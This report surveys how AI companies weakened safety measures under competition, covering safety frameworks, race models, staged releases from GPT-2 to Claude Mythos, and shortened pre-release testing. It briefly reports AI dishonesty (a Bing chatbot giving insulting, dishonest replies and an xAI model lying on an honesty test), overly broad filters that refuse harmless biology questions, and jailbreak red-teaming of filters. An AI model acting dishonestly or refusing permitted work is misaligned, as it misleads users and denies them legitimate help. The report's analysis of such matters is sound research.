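# Safety features AI companies weakened or dropped under commercial pressure

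## What counts as weakening a safeguard, and why competition might cause it

Since about 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) companies have announced measures to limit the harm their products might do. They have withheld models from the public, set aside time for testing, forbidden military uses, put hidden marks in AI-made images and trained chatbots to decline some requests. Many of these measures have since become weaker. A common explanation is that a company that keeps a costly precaution falls behind rivals that do without it. That is sometimes right, but companies also drop precautions for other reasons, so each case needs checking.

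A safeguard is a publicly announced measure or rule meant to reduce harm from an AI system. A loosening is any change that makes a safeguard weaker. It can take several forms:

- Rewriting the rule in softer words. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote "would" in its February 2025 safety rules and "may" in the August version, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found.
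- Adding an exception. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes how xAI barred any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test, then released one that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model.
- Making it conditional. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited its promise to delay dangerous models to times when it believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.
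- Postponing it. xAI published its full safety rules six months after its own deadline.
- Not carrying it out. By Gallagher's account, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without some safeguards that its own rules required for a model so capable at hacking; OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous.

Calling a change a loosening doesn't mean it was right or wrong. For example, a company that removes a useless filter has loosened a safeguard, but it may well have been right to do so.

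### The documents that hold the promises

A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. When a company releases a new frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the results of its safety tests (Google calls it a model card). Readers have to take parts of the card on trust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results in that card depend on internal test set-ups and computing budgets that outsiders do not have, and that this is common across the industry.

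A usage policy says what customers may do with a company's models, such as whether an army may use them to choose targets. Refusal rules cover which requests a model declines. A company can loosen one without changing the other.

The most elaborate of these documents is the safety framework, which is a company's published rules for testing frontier models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological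 weapon. Eight contain conditions for halting a model's development if those safeguards are not ready, which is one kind of pause commitment.

A company's framework may bind it only loosely. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks tend to use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause. Breaches of such vague promises are hard to identify, so counting broken promises will make the companies that promised least look better than they should.

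### Finding out why a safeguard changed

Evidence about causes comes in three grades. A stated cause is one the company itself gave. For example, Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A reported cause comes from documents or insiders. A petition for slower development, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, comes close to this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down alone, though they were describing the industry and not any particular safeguard. An inferred cause rests only on timing.

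All three kinds of evidence can mislead. Companies choose which reasons to publish, and blaming rivals sounds better than admitting they wanted revenue. Insiders may have seen only part of a decision, or have quarrelled with the people who made it. Timing is the weakest evidence, because large developers release models so often that almost any edit will fall close to a rival's launch. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's switch from "would" to "may", and they point out that a company might soften its public text because it had learned something, or even while tightening its internal practice. Competition may have caused xAI's change, but that is an inference.

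Four other explanations deserve a check each time:

- The safeguard did not work. In that case there should be failures or test results to point to. Anthropic (2026) gave a reason of this type for its February revision, writing that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".
- It blocked harmless uses. Then there should be counts of wrongly refused requests, or complaints from people with ordinary reasons for asking, such as nurses or novelists.
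- The feared risk did not appear. This needs someone to have looked for the harm after release and found little of it. An absence of news is weaker evidence.
- A government demanded the change. An order, a contract or a threat should then be on record. The US Defense Department, for instance, cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, as Axios reported. (Anthropic held to that refusal, so this was pressure without a loosening.)

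Several of these causes can apply at once. A filter that rejects innocent questions is a technical defect, and it also sends customers to another company's chatbot. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the company would have made the same change without rivals. It would probably have repaired the filter anyway, but it would have had much less reason to cut a month of testing.

### Two companies and one safeguard

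Competition can weaken safeguards even when no company is reckless. In a simple example, two companies are each deciding whether to keep a safeguard that costs money or takes time. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that company earns 13, because it launches sooner or serves customers the other turns away, while the company that kept it earns 4. If both drop it, each earns 7, because neither gains an edge and both lose money from accidents and lost trust.

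Suppose two rival companies have the same safeguard. If one keeps it, the other earns 10 by keeping its own or 13 by dropping it. If one drops it, the other earns 4 by keeping its own or 7 by dropping it. Each company earns 3 more by dropping the safeguard whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 7, when they could have earned 10 by both keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the AI companies' position in July 2026. A sincere promise from the rival to keep its safeguard does not help, because a company that believes the promise still earns more by dropping its own.

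With a penalty of 4 for dropping the safeguard, a company that drops it while its rival keeps it is left with 9, less than the 10 it would get by keeping it. If both drop it, each is left with 3, and either would get 4 by keeping it instead. Keeping the safeguard is therefore better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both companies keep it and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 3 has this effect if violations are always caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty must exceed 6.

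Customers can have the same effect. Suppose they add 4 to the earnings of each company that keeps the safeguard. If its rival keeps the safeguard, a company then earns 14 by keeping it too and 13 by dropping it. If the rival drops it, the company earns 8 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it.

| One company's earnings | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Original case: keep | 10 | 4 |
| Original case: drop | 13 | 7 |
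| Penalty of 4: keep | 10 | 4 |
| Penalty of 4: drop | 9 | 3 |
| Customers add 4: keep | 14 | 8 |
| Customers add 4: drop | 13 | 7 |

Customers may reward a safeguard only when it sets one company apart. In that case, a company that keeps the safeguard while its rival drops it earns 8, and the rival still earns 13. If both keep it, they go back to earning 10 each. As a result, one company keeps the safeguard and sells to the buyers who care about it, the other drops it, and neither can gain by switching.

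### The race models behind the argument

The numbers above are illustrative, but there is published research behind the reasoning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

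Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Giving up a sliver of safety improves a team's chance of winning, which is worth *s* × *e*/*μ* per unit of safety given up. It also makes disaster likelier if the team was going to win anyway, which costs 1/*n* per unit. The two balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

with *s* capped at 1. Set *μ* and *e* to 1, and two teams settle at a safety level of one half, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. Halve the enmity between two teams and it falls to zero. The odd result concerns information. If the two teams at full enmity can see each other's capabilities, the risk goes up, from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a close second behind it cannot afford much caution.

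In this race, the first to arrive decides everything. Selling AI is not much like that so far, because companies release model after model and the second-best one still finds buyers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the argument to more ordinary commercial competition. All three worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) repeated their warning that competition could lead companies to under-invest in safety.

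Their condition for keeping a safeguard is a comparison of averages. Let *p* be the chance, in one company's estimate, that its rival keeps the safeguard. Keeping is worthwhile if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is what the company earns if both keep, *b* if it keeps alone, *c* if it drops alone and *d* if both drop. With the earnings from the original two-company case, the left side comes to 4 + 6*p* and the right side to 7 + 6*p*, so no amount of trust is enough. But suppose mutual keeping were worth 14 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged. The left side becomes 4 + 10*p*, and keeping pays once *p* is above 75%. Trust is one of five things that Askell and colleagues list as helping cooperation. The others all change the payoffs: more to gain when both keep, less to lose by keeping alone, less to gain by dropping alone, and a worse result when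 both drop.

They also ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and buyers already make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. These forces are weaker for AI companies, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They also give two reasons to be less pessimistic. Being first may be worth little, which would remove much of the reason to hurry. And companies that interact repeatedly can retaliate against each other's lapses, which makes cooperation easier than a one-round payoff table suggests.

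In later work, the outcome depends on how dangerous the race is to the racers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, where a disaster would end the profits of both. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and mutual restraint is the only one when the risk is high. In between, either can last. Secrecy hurts in this model because a firm with hidden capabilities can build up a lead before its rival can respond. This seems to reverse what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, probably because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, while these firms can watch each other and react.

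There is little direct evidence on behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants, who chose in each round between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but carried a growing chance of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had, or when they had fallen behind. Both patterns fit the race argument, but they come from exploratory analysis. The hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it, were not supported. The participants were also individuals playing for a payoff, whose situation is very different from that of a company with a legal department.

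### The "race to the top"

Some people in the industry hold that competition can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic describes a "race to the top" as one in which "different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken" their safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also argues for slower AI development, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Amodei grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He also acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more power to improve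 the others' practices but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

This corresponds to the case in the two-company example where customers add 4 for keeping the safeguard, except that some of the 4 comes from job candidates. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives theoretical support for part of this. It models firms that build competing products on one supplier's AI model, and finds that competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier, however, may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. The paper's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophes.

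It is unclear whether the real reward is anywhere near large enough. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023. That is a real effect, but publishing a framework is much easier than obeying it when a launch is at stake. The story about recruits is a recollection by the person whose strategy it supports. Customers provided more independent evidence in early 2026, when Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. But Axios reported that OpenAI had announced its own deal to supply classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. A download ranking also does not show how much money the refusal brought in or cost.

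## Releasing models in stages or to limited users

A company that doesn't know how people will misuse a model can release it in stages. It first gives the model to a small group or publishes a weaker version, watches what happens, and widens access if the results are reassuring. OpenAI tried this in 2019, publishing its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It also shared the largest version early with four research organisations, whose findings could have changed the release schedule.

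A company keeps more control over a model if it runs the model itself and customers use it over the internet, because it can read their requests, block some of them and close accounts. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back.

Watching a small group of users can also miss rare misuse. If 1,000 people try a model and none of them misuses it, the true rate of misuse could still be about 0.3%, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, 3,000 of a million users would misuse the model. This estimate assumes that the company notices every misuse and that the first users resemble the later ones, but companies tend to choose first users they trust.

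A company loosens a staged release if it widens access before it has the evidence it said it would wait for, or if it skips a check. Reaching the last stage is not in itself a loosening, since wider access is the purpose. Rivals can hurry the decision to widen access by taking customers from a company that still restricts it. They can also make the restriction pointless by publishing an equally capable model, which people with bad intentions will use instead. People tend to call both competitive pressure, but a charity with no customers might open up its model for the second reason.

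### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 only predicted the next word of a text, but did so well enough to write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). The larger versions followed about three months apart. Their sizes appear here in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), next to the credibility scores that people gave their output in a Cornell University survey.

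| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave the small final increase, from 6.72 to 6.91, as one reason it was comfortable with the full release. That was reasonable as an argument about the last increase, but the larger one had come with the August model, which was already public.

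Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. For example, suppose that 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It would then flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

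OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway, on 5 November. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and it acknowledged that motivated people could build such a model without its help. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

The release looks more like the completion of a plan than a retreat, which is how The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) treated it. In August OpenAI had announced that it would publish the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or actual misuse changed its mind, and it then did so. However, the February statement contained no such schedule, and OpenAI never named a result that would have stopped the release, so the plan would have been hard to break.

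Little evidence points to commercial pressure. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so the release brought in no sales. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but nothing public links the investment to the release schedule. The stated reason was that the restriction no longer achieved much, and the replications support this. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger TheZvi calls GPT-2 harmless but thinks the worry was "highly reasonable" at the time.

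### The waiting lists for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that it announced in June 2020. It ran the model on its own servers, charged for its use and made developers join a waiting list. Unlike GPT-2's staged release, this kind of staging delays revenue, because customers on the waiting list aren't paying yet.

OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021, crediting better safeguards, including a content filter and versions of the model that followed instructions more reliably. By then, the Israeli company AI21 Labs had been offering a model of similar size without a waiting list for three months. The timing suggests that commercial pressure may have contributed, but this inference is weak because the timing fits OpenAI's explanation equally well, and OpenAI still had usage rules and could cut off anyone who broke them.

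The timing suggests commercial pressure more strongly in the case of DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI introduced it to a small group of testers in April 2022 and began inviting a million people from the waiting list in July. On 22 August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator of comparable quality. Anyone could download its weights, and users could switch off its safety filter. OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days later. It again gave technical reasons, saying that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and that it had new ways of detecting misuse.

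OpenAI sent the first of its million DALL-E 2 invitations a month before Stable Diffusion came out, so Stable Diffusion cannot have prompted OpenAI to start widening access. It may have led OpenAI to lift the remaining limits on access sooner, because customers now had a free alternative and people who wanted to make abusive images no longer needed DALL-E 2. OpenAI has not published anything showing which of these reasons mattered, if either did.

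### LLaMA and the limits of lending out weights

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, for non-commercial work only, and approved applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect.

Meta's safeguard failed because it relied on the discretion of every recipient, not because a rival or customer pushed the company into the leak. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

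In July 2023 Meta chose to publish Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including businesses, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence. Its main safety argument was that more people would find and fix the model's flaws. In an essay a year later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also gave commercial reasons. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it little, and less than it costs companies that do sell access. Meta also did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. These reasons have little to do with keeping up in a race. The leak presumably made the decision easier too, since it had already shown what happened when LLaMA's weights were public, but Meta did not give that as its reason.

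### Bard and Bing, early 2023

Google had given the public little access to its conversational models before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal Google presentation in which the company proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of Google's responsible-AI review had overruled colleagues who judged it not ready. She replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

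Google changed its standard for starting a release, though it still released Bard in stages, beginning with a waiting list. The evidence for what caused the change is better than for any of OpenAI's releases, because a presentation and several insiders connect it to ChatGPT. That cause is still only reported, since outsiders have seen the presentation only through the newspaper's account, and Google itself described Bard as an experiment with added guardrails.

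Microsoft may have skipped a safety check altogether, though its case is less clear. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before release. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and has written that it used them for GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3. In June 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a different account in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He recalled that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He also thought the board rarely slowed anything down.

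Microsoft denied this, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time. Later reports support Kokotajlo's account. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell his own board of directors. Madhyamam Online, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. It also reports that Microsoft confirmed, after the investigation appeared, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

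So the test itself is no longer in dispute. Microsoft's confirmation, as Madhyamam Online describes it, covers which model was running and not the missing approval, for which the evidence is still what insiders told journalists. (Microsoft's statement that the safety board reviewed GPT-4 could also be true, if the review came after the test had begun.)

Microsoft's reasons for going ahead have to be inferred. Kokotajlo placed the test in 2022, and ChatGPT only appeared at the very end of that November, so the rush that followed ChatGPT doesn't explain the test very well. Fortune (2023) also found that users in India seemed to have run into trouble with the chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023. They may have been part of a separate trial, since Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on earlier models. If Microsoft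 was racing anyone when it began the GPT-4 test, it was probably Google, whose dominance of web search it had been trying to weaken for years.

The public launch of the new Bing in February 2023 is a clearer example of competition hastening a release. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by techyes, OpenAI warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers, and Microsoft launched anyway. That week, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Within days, users found that the chatbot's replies could be insulting, dishonest and sulky. In one widely read exchange, it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him. Microsoft then limited its replies. But Microsoft also had an argument for launching early that did not depend on Google. Yusuf Mehdi, one of its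 vice presidents, told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his remark with disapproval.

Mehdi was roughly describing staged release, and Bing was also open to only a limited set of users at first. But the same reasoning can justify almost any launch, because if a company can find problems only by letting the public in, a known problem is no longer a reason to wait.

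### Mythos, 2026

For the next three years, companies usually tested a model for some weeks and then released it to everyone. Anthropic departed from this on 7 April 2026, when its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

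TheZvi calls this the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public altogether, though Google also kept models in its laboratories before 2023. The comparison with GPT-2 is still useful because Anthropic had a list of working attacks, whereas OpenAI could not specify what it feared.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its safety framework. The restriction therefore went further than the company's own rules required, and Anthropic could reverse it without breaking them.

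Limited access also makes it less clear when a model counts as released. Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks on 7 April, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. A post on the forum GreaterWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the framework required that discussion earlier.

The widening went quickly:

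- On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.
- On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.
- On 21 August, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not give the model instructions of their own.
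- On 6 October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, which replaced the original partnership.
- In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offered the newest version by application to vetted security teams and life scientists. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced a halt to general releases of new frontier models, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) opened Mythos 5.2 to government security teams.

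(The US government interrupted this sequence in June by ordering Anthropic to withdraw both models for a few weeks.)

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after saying "we do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had at first judged the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic had strengthened the model's filters in the meantime, so Stan (2026) was not quite right to write, in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, that the company "released that model anyway". The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. Mythos Preview already had some for chemical and biological weapons, but Fable 5's cover more kinds of request. If a request seems to concern hacking, almost anything in biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's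 abilities, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had said in April that it would need better protections, above all against hacking, before any wide release. Whether it loosened its safeguards by replacing restricted access with broader filtering depends on how good the filtering is.

The evidence on that is fairly good but comes mostly from Anthropic. The company reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on every kind of request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

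On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". On 9 June, it called its safeguards "now robust enough". Anthropic described months of improvements, so the work must have been well advanced by 2 June. The earlier statement may have meant safeguards that were both strong and precise, while Fable 5's were only strong. Fable 5's safeguards sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker model.

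Anthropic said it accepted this because its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It did not name competition as a cause, but one can infer it from the company's forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Stan also notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market during the same half-year. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* finds the release understandable on economic grounds.

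### Why restriction became affordable again

In 2021 and 2022, companies that used a waiting list turned away people who wanted to pay. By 2026, Anthropic could sell nearly all of a model's capabilities and hold back only the dangerous ones. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker model. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, the public Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Most customers would hardly notice the difference, but a security researcher or a virologist would. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers these users to the verification programmes. Both models now cost $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, so vetted customers do not pay extra.

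The full restriction of April and May is harder to explain, because Anthropic was then holding back everything. One reason is that it had a lead. The customers it turned away could not yet buy an equally capable model elsewhere, so for a few months it avoided the usual penalty for being the only cautious company. Another is that OpenAI was doing something similar. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI also gave unrestricted versions of its best hacking models only to vetted researchers and partners.

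The likely victims were also unusually well placed to reward caution. Askell and colleagues had argued that the market does little for AI safety because much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Here the harm would have fallen on large software companies and a bank, several of which were Anthropic's customers or suppliers. The developer Simon Willison, who was among those left out, called the limited release bad news for people who were not trusted partners but thought the trade-off reasonable.

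Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so some of the limits on access to Mythos Preview may not have lost it any sales. It at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and gave capacity, not safety, as the reason. The same shortage could have limited a general release of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had priced that model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than double Fable 5's price in June. But the restricted programme was not cheap for Anthropic, which promised its partners up to $100 million in free use.

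Anthropic has never said that it restricted Mythos because its commercial position allowed it to, so all of this is inference. Of these explanations, Anthropic's lead seems the most important and the least likely to last. If another company releases a model of the same class without safeguards, Anthropic will lose customers by holding back, and attackers will have the tool anyway. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that independent testers examine every sufficiently large model before release, and that the government be able to block those that fail. Such a law would also apply to rivals, so a company could keep a restriction in place even after losing its lead.

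## Time, computing power and published reports for safety testing

A staged release relies on the first users to reveal what a model can do. Companies are also supposed to look for dangers themselves before launch. This testing takes specialists and computing power and delays the launch, so a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to cut it back. Most of the evidence that companies have done so concerns OpenAI, partly because so many of its employees have talked to journalists.

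### What testers do before a release

After a model's main training ends, developers train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests, which produces a series of intermediate versions called checkpoints. Meanwhile, testers try to find out the worst the model could do. Asking it directly is not enough, because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still contain the answer, and somebody may find a way to extract it.

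Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use the most powerful settings, the best available software tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a subject such as virology to see how far a determined attacker could get. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better technique.

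Some safety testing goes faster with more computers because many attempts can run at once. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, ten attempts have a 40% chance of showing at least one success, and fifty have a 92% chance.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model as an adversary would, is much harder to speed up. A biologist reads an answer, notices what is missing and thinks of a better question, and the useful discovery may come after weeks of this. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. Slower still are trials that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that none had run such a trial on the flagship model it examined. (It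 does list early results from an outside laboratory trial among Google's evidence on Gemini.)

A company must also decide which version of a model to test. If training continues after the tests, the results describe a version that nobody will use. But the final version is ready only at the end of development, when the launch date may already be set, and the company still needs time to fix any problems the testers find.

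### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of testing and adjustment. Microsoft seems to have run its trial of the model in India during those months, so some of the public used it before its release.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of OpenAI's safety framework. The company squeezed the framework's tests into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people described the pressure. One said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

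A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed the one-week schedule but thought it was long enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. But the team had to warn the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have little time to read them. The team member admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and recalled that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

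Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting even less time. Eight employees and outside testers told the paper they had "just days" for work that would normally get several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that in some cases they had less than a week. The model they were testing was o3, which works through problems at length before it answers.

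| Model | Release | Reported time for testing | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months, including repairs | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for severe-risk tests | Employees, confirmed by OpenAI's preparedness team |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days for some testers | Eight people who spoke to the Financial Times |

These figures measure somewhat different things. GPT-4's six months included fixing the model, and OpenAI had to invent many of the tests as it went along. GPT-4o's week covered only the tests for severe risks, and outside red-teamers had been working with earlier versions since March. The drop from six months to one week therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much OpenAI cut its testing. The testers' own comparison is better evidence, because some of them were being asked to do familiar work in a fraction of the usual time.

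The evidence that competition was responsible is fairly strong, though it comes from press reports and not from OpenAI's own statements. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the Financial Times' sources thought OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI launched it the day before the conference.

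There are no comparable figures for the 2026 models. Companies publish hundreds of pages on what they tested but rarely say how long the tests took. They reveal more about which version they tested, another subject of complaint in 2025. That year, a former OpenAI employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final model, while OpenAI maintained that the two were nearly identical. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI released the same version of GPT-5.5 that went through its final round of tests. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.7, and Meta with Muse Spark. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round but described the changes.

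The institute also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. OpenAI's testing could therefore be short and still more extensive than other companies' testing. However, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That matters more now than in 2023, because a model working inside the company could damage its research or security. OpenAI did accept a delay for that reason in 2026, when it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

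### OpenAI's case for automated tests

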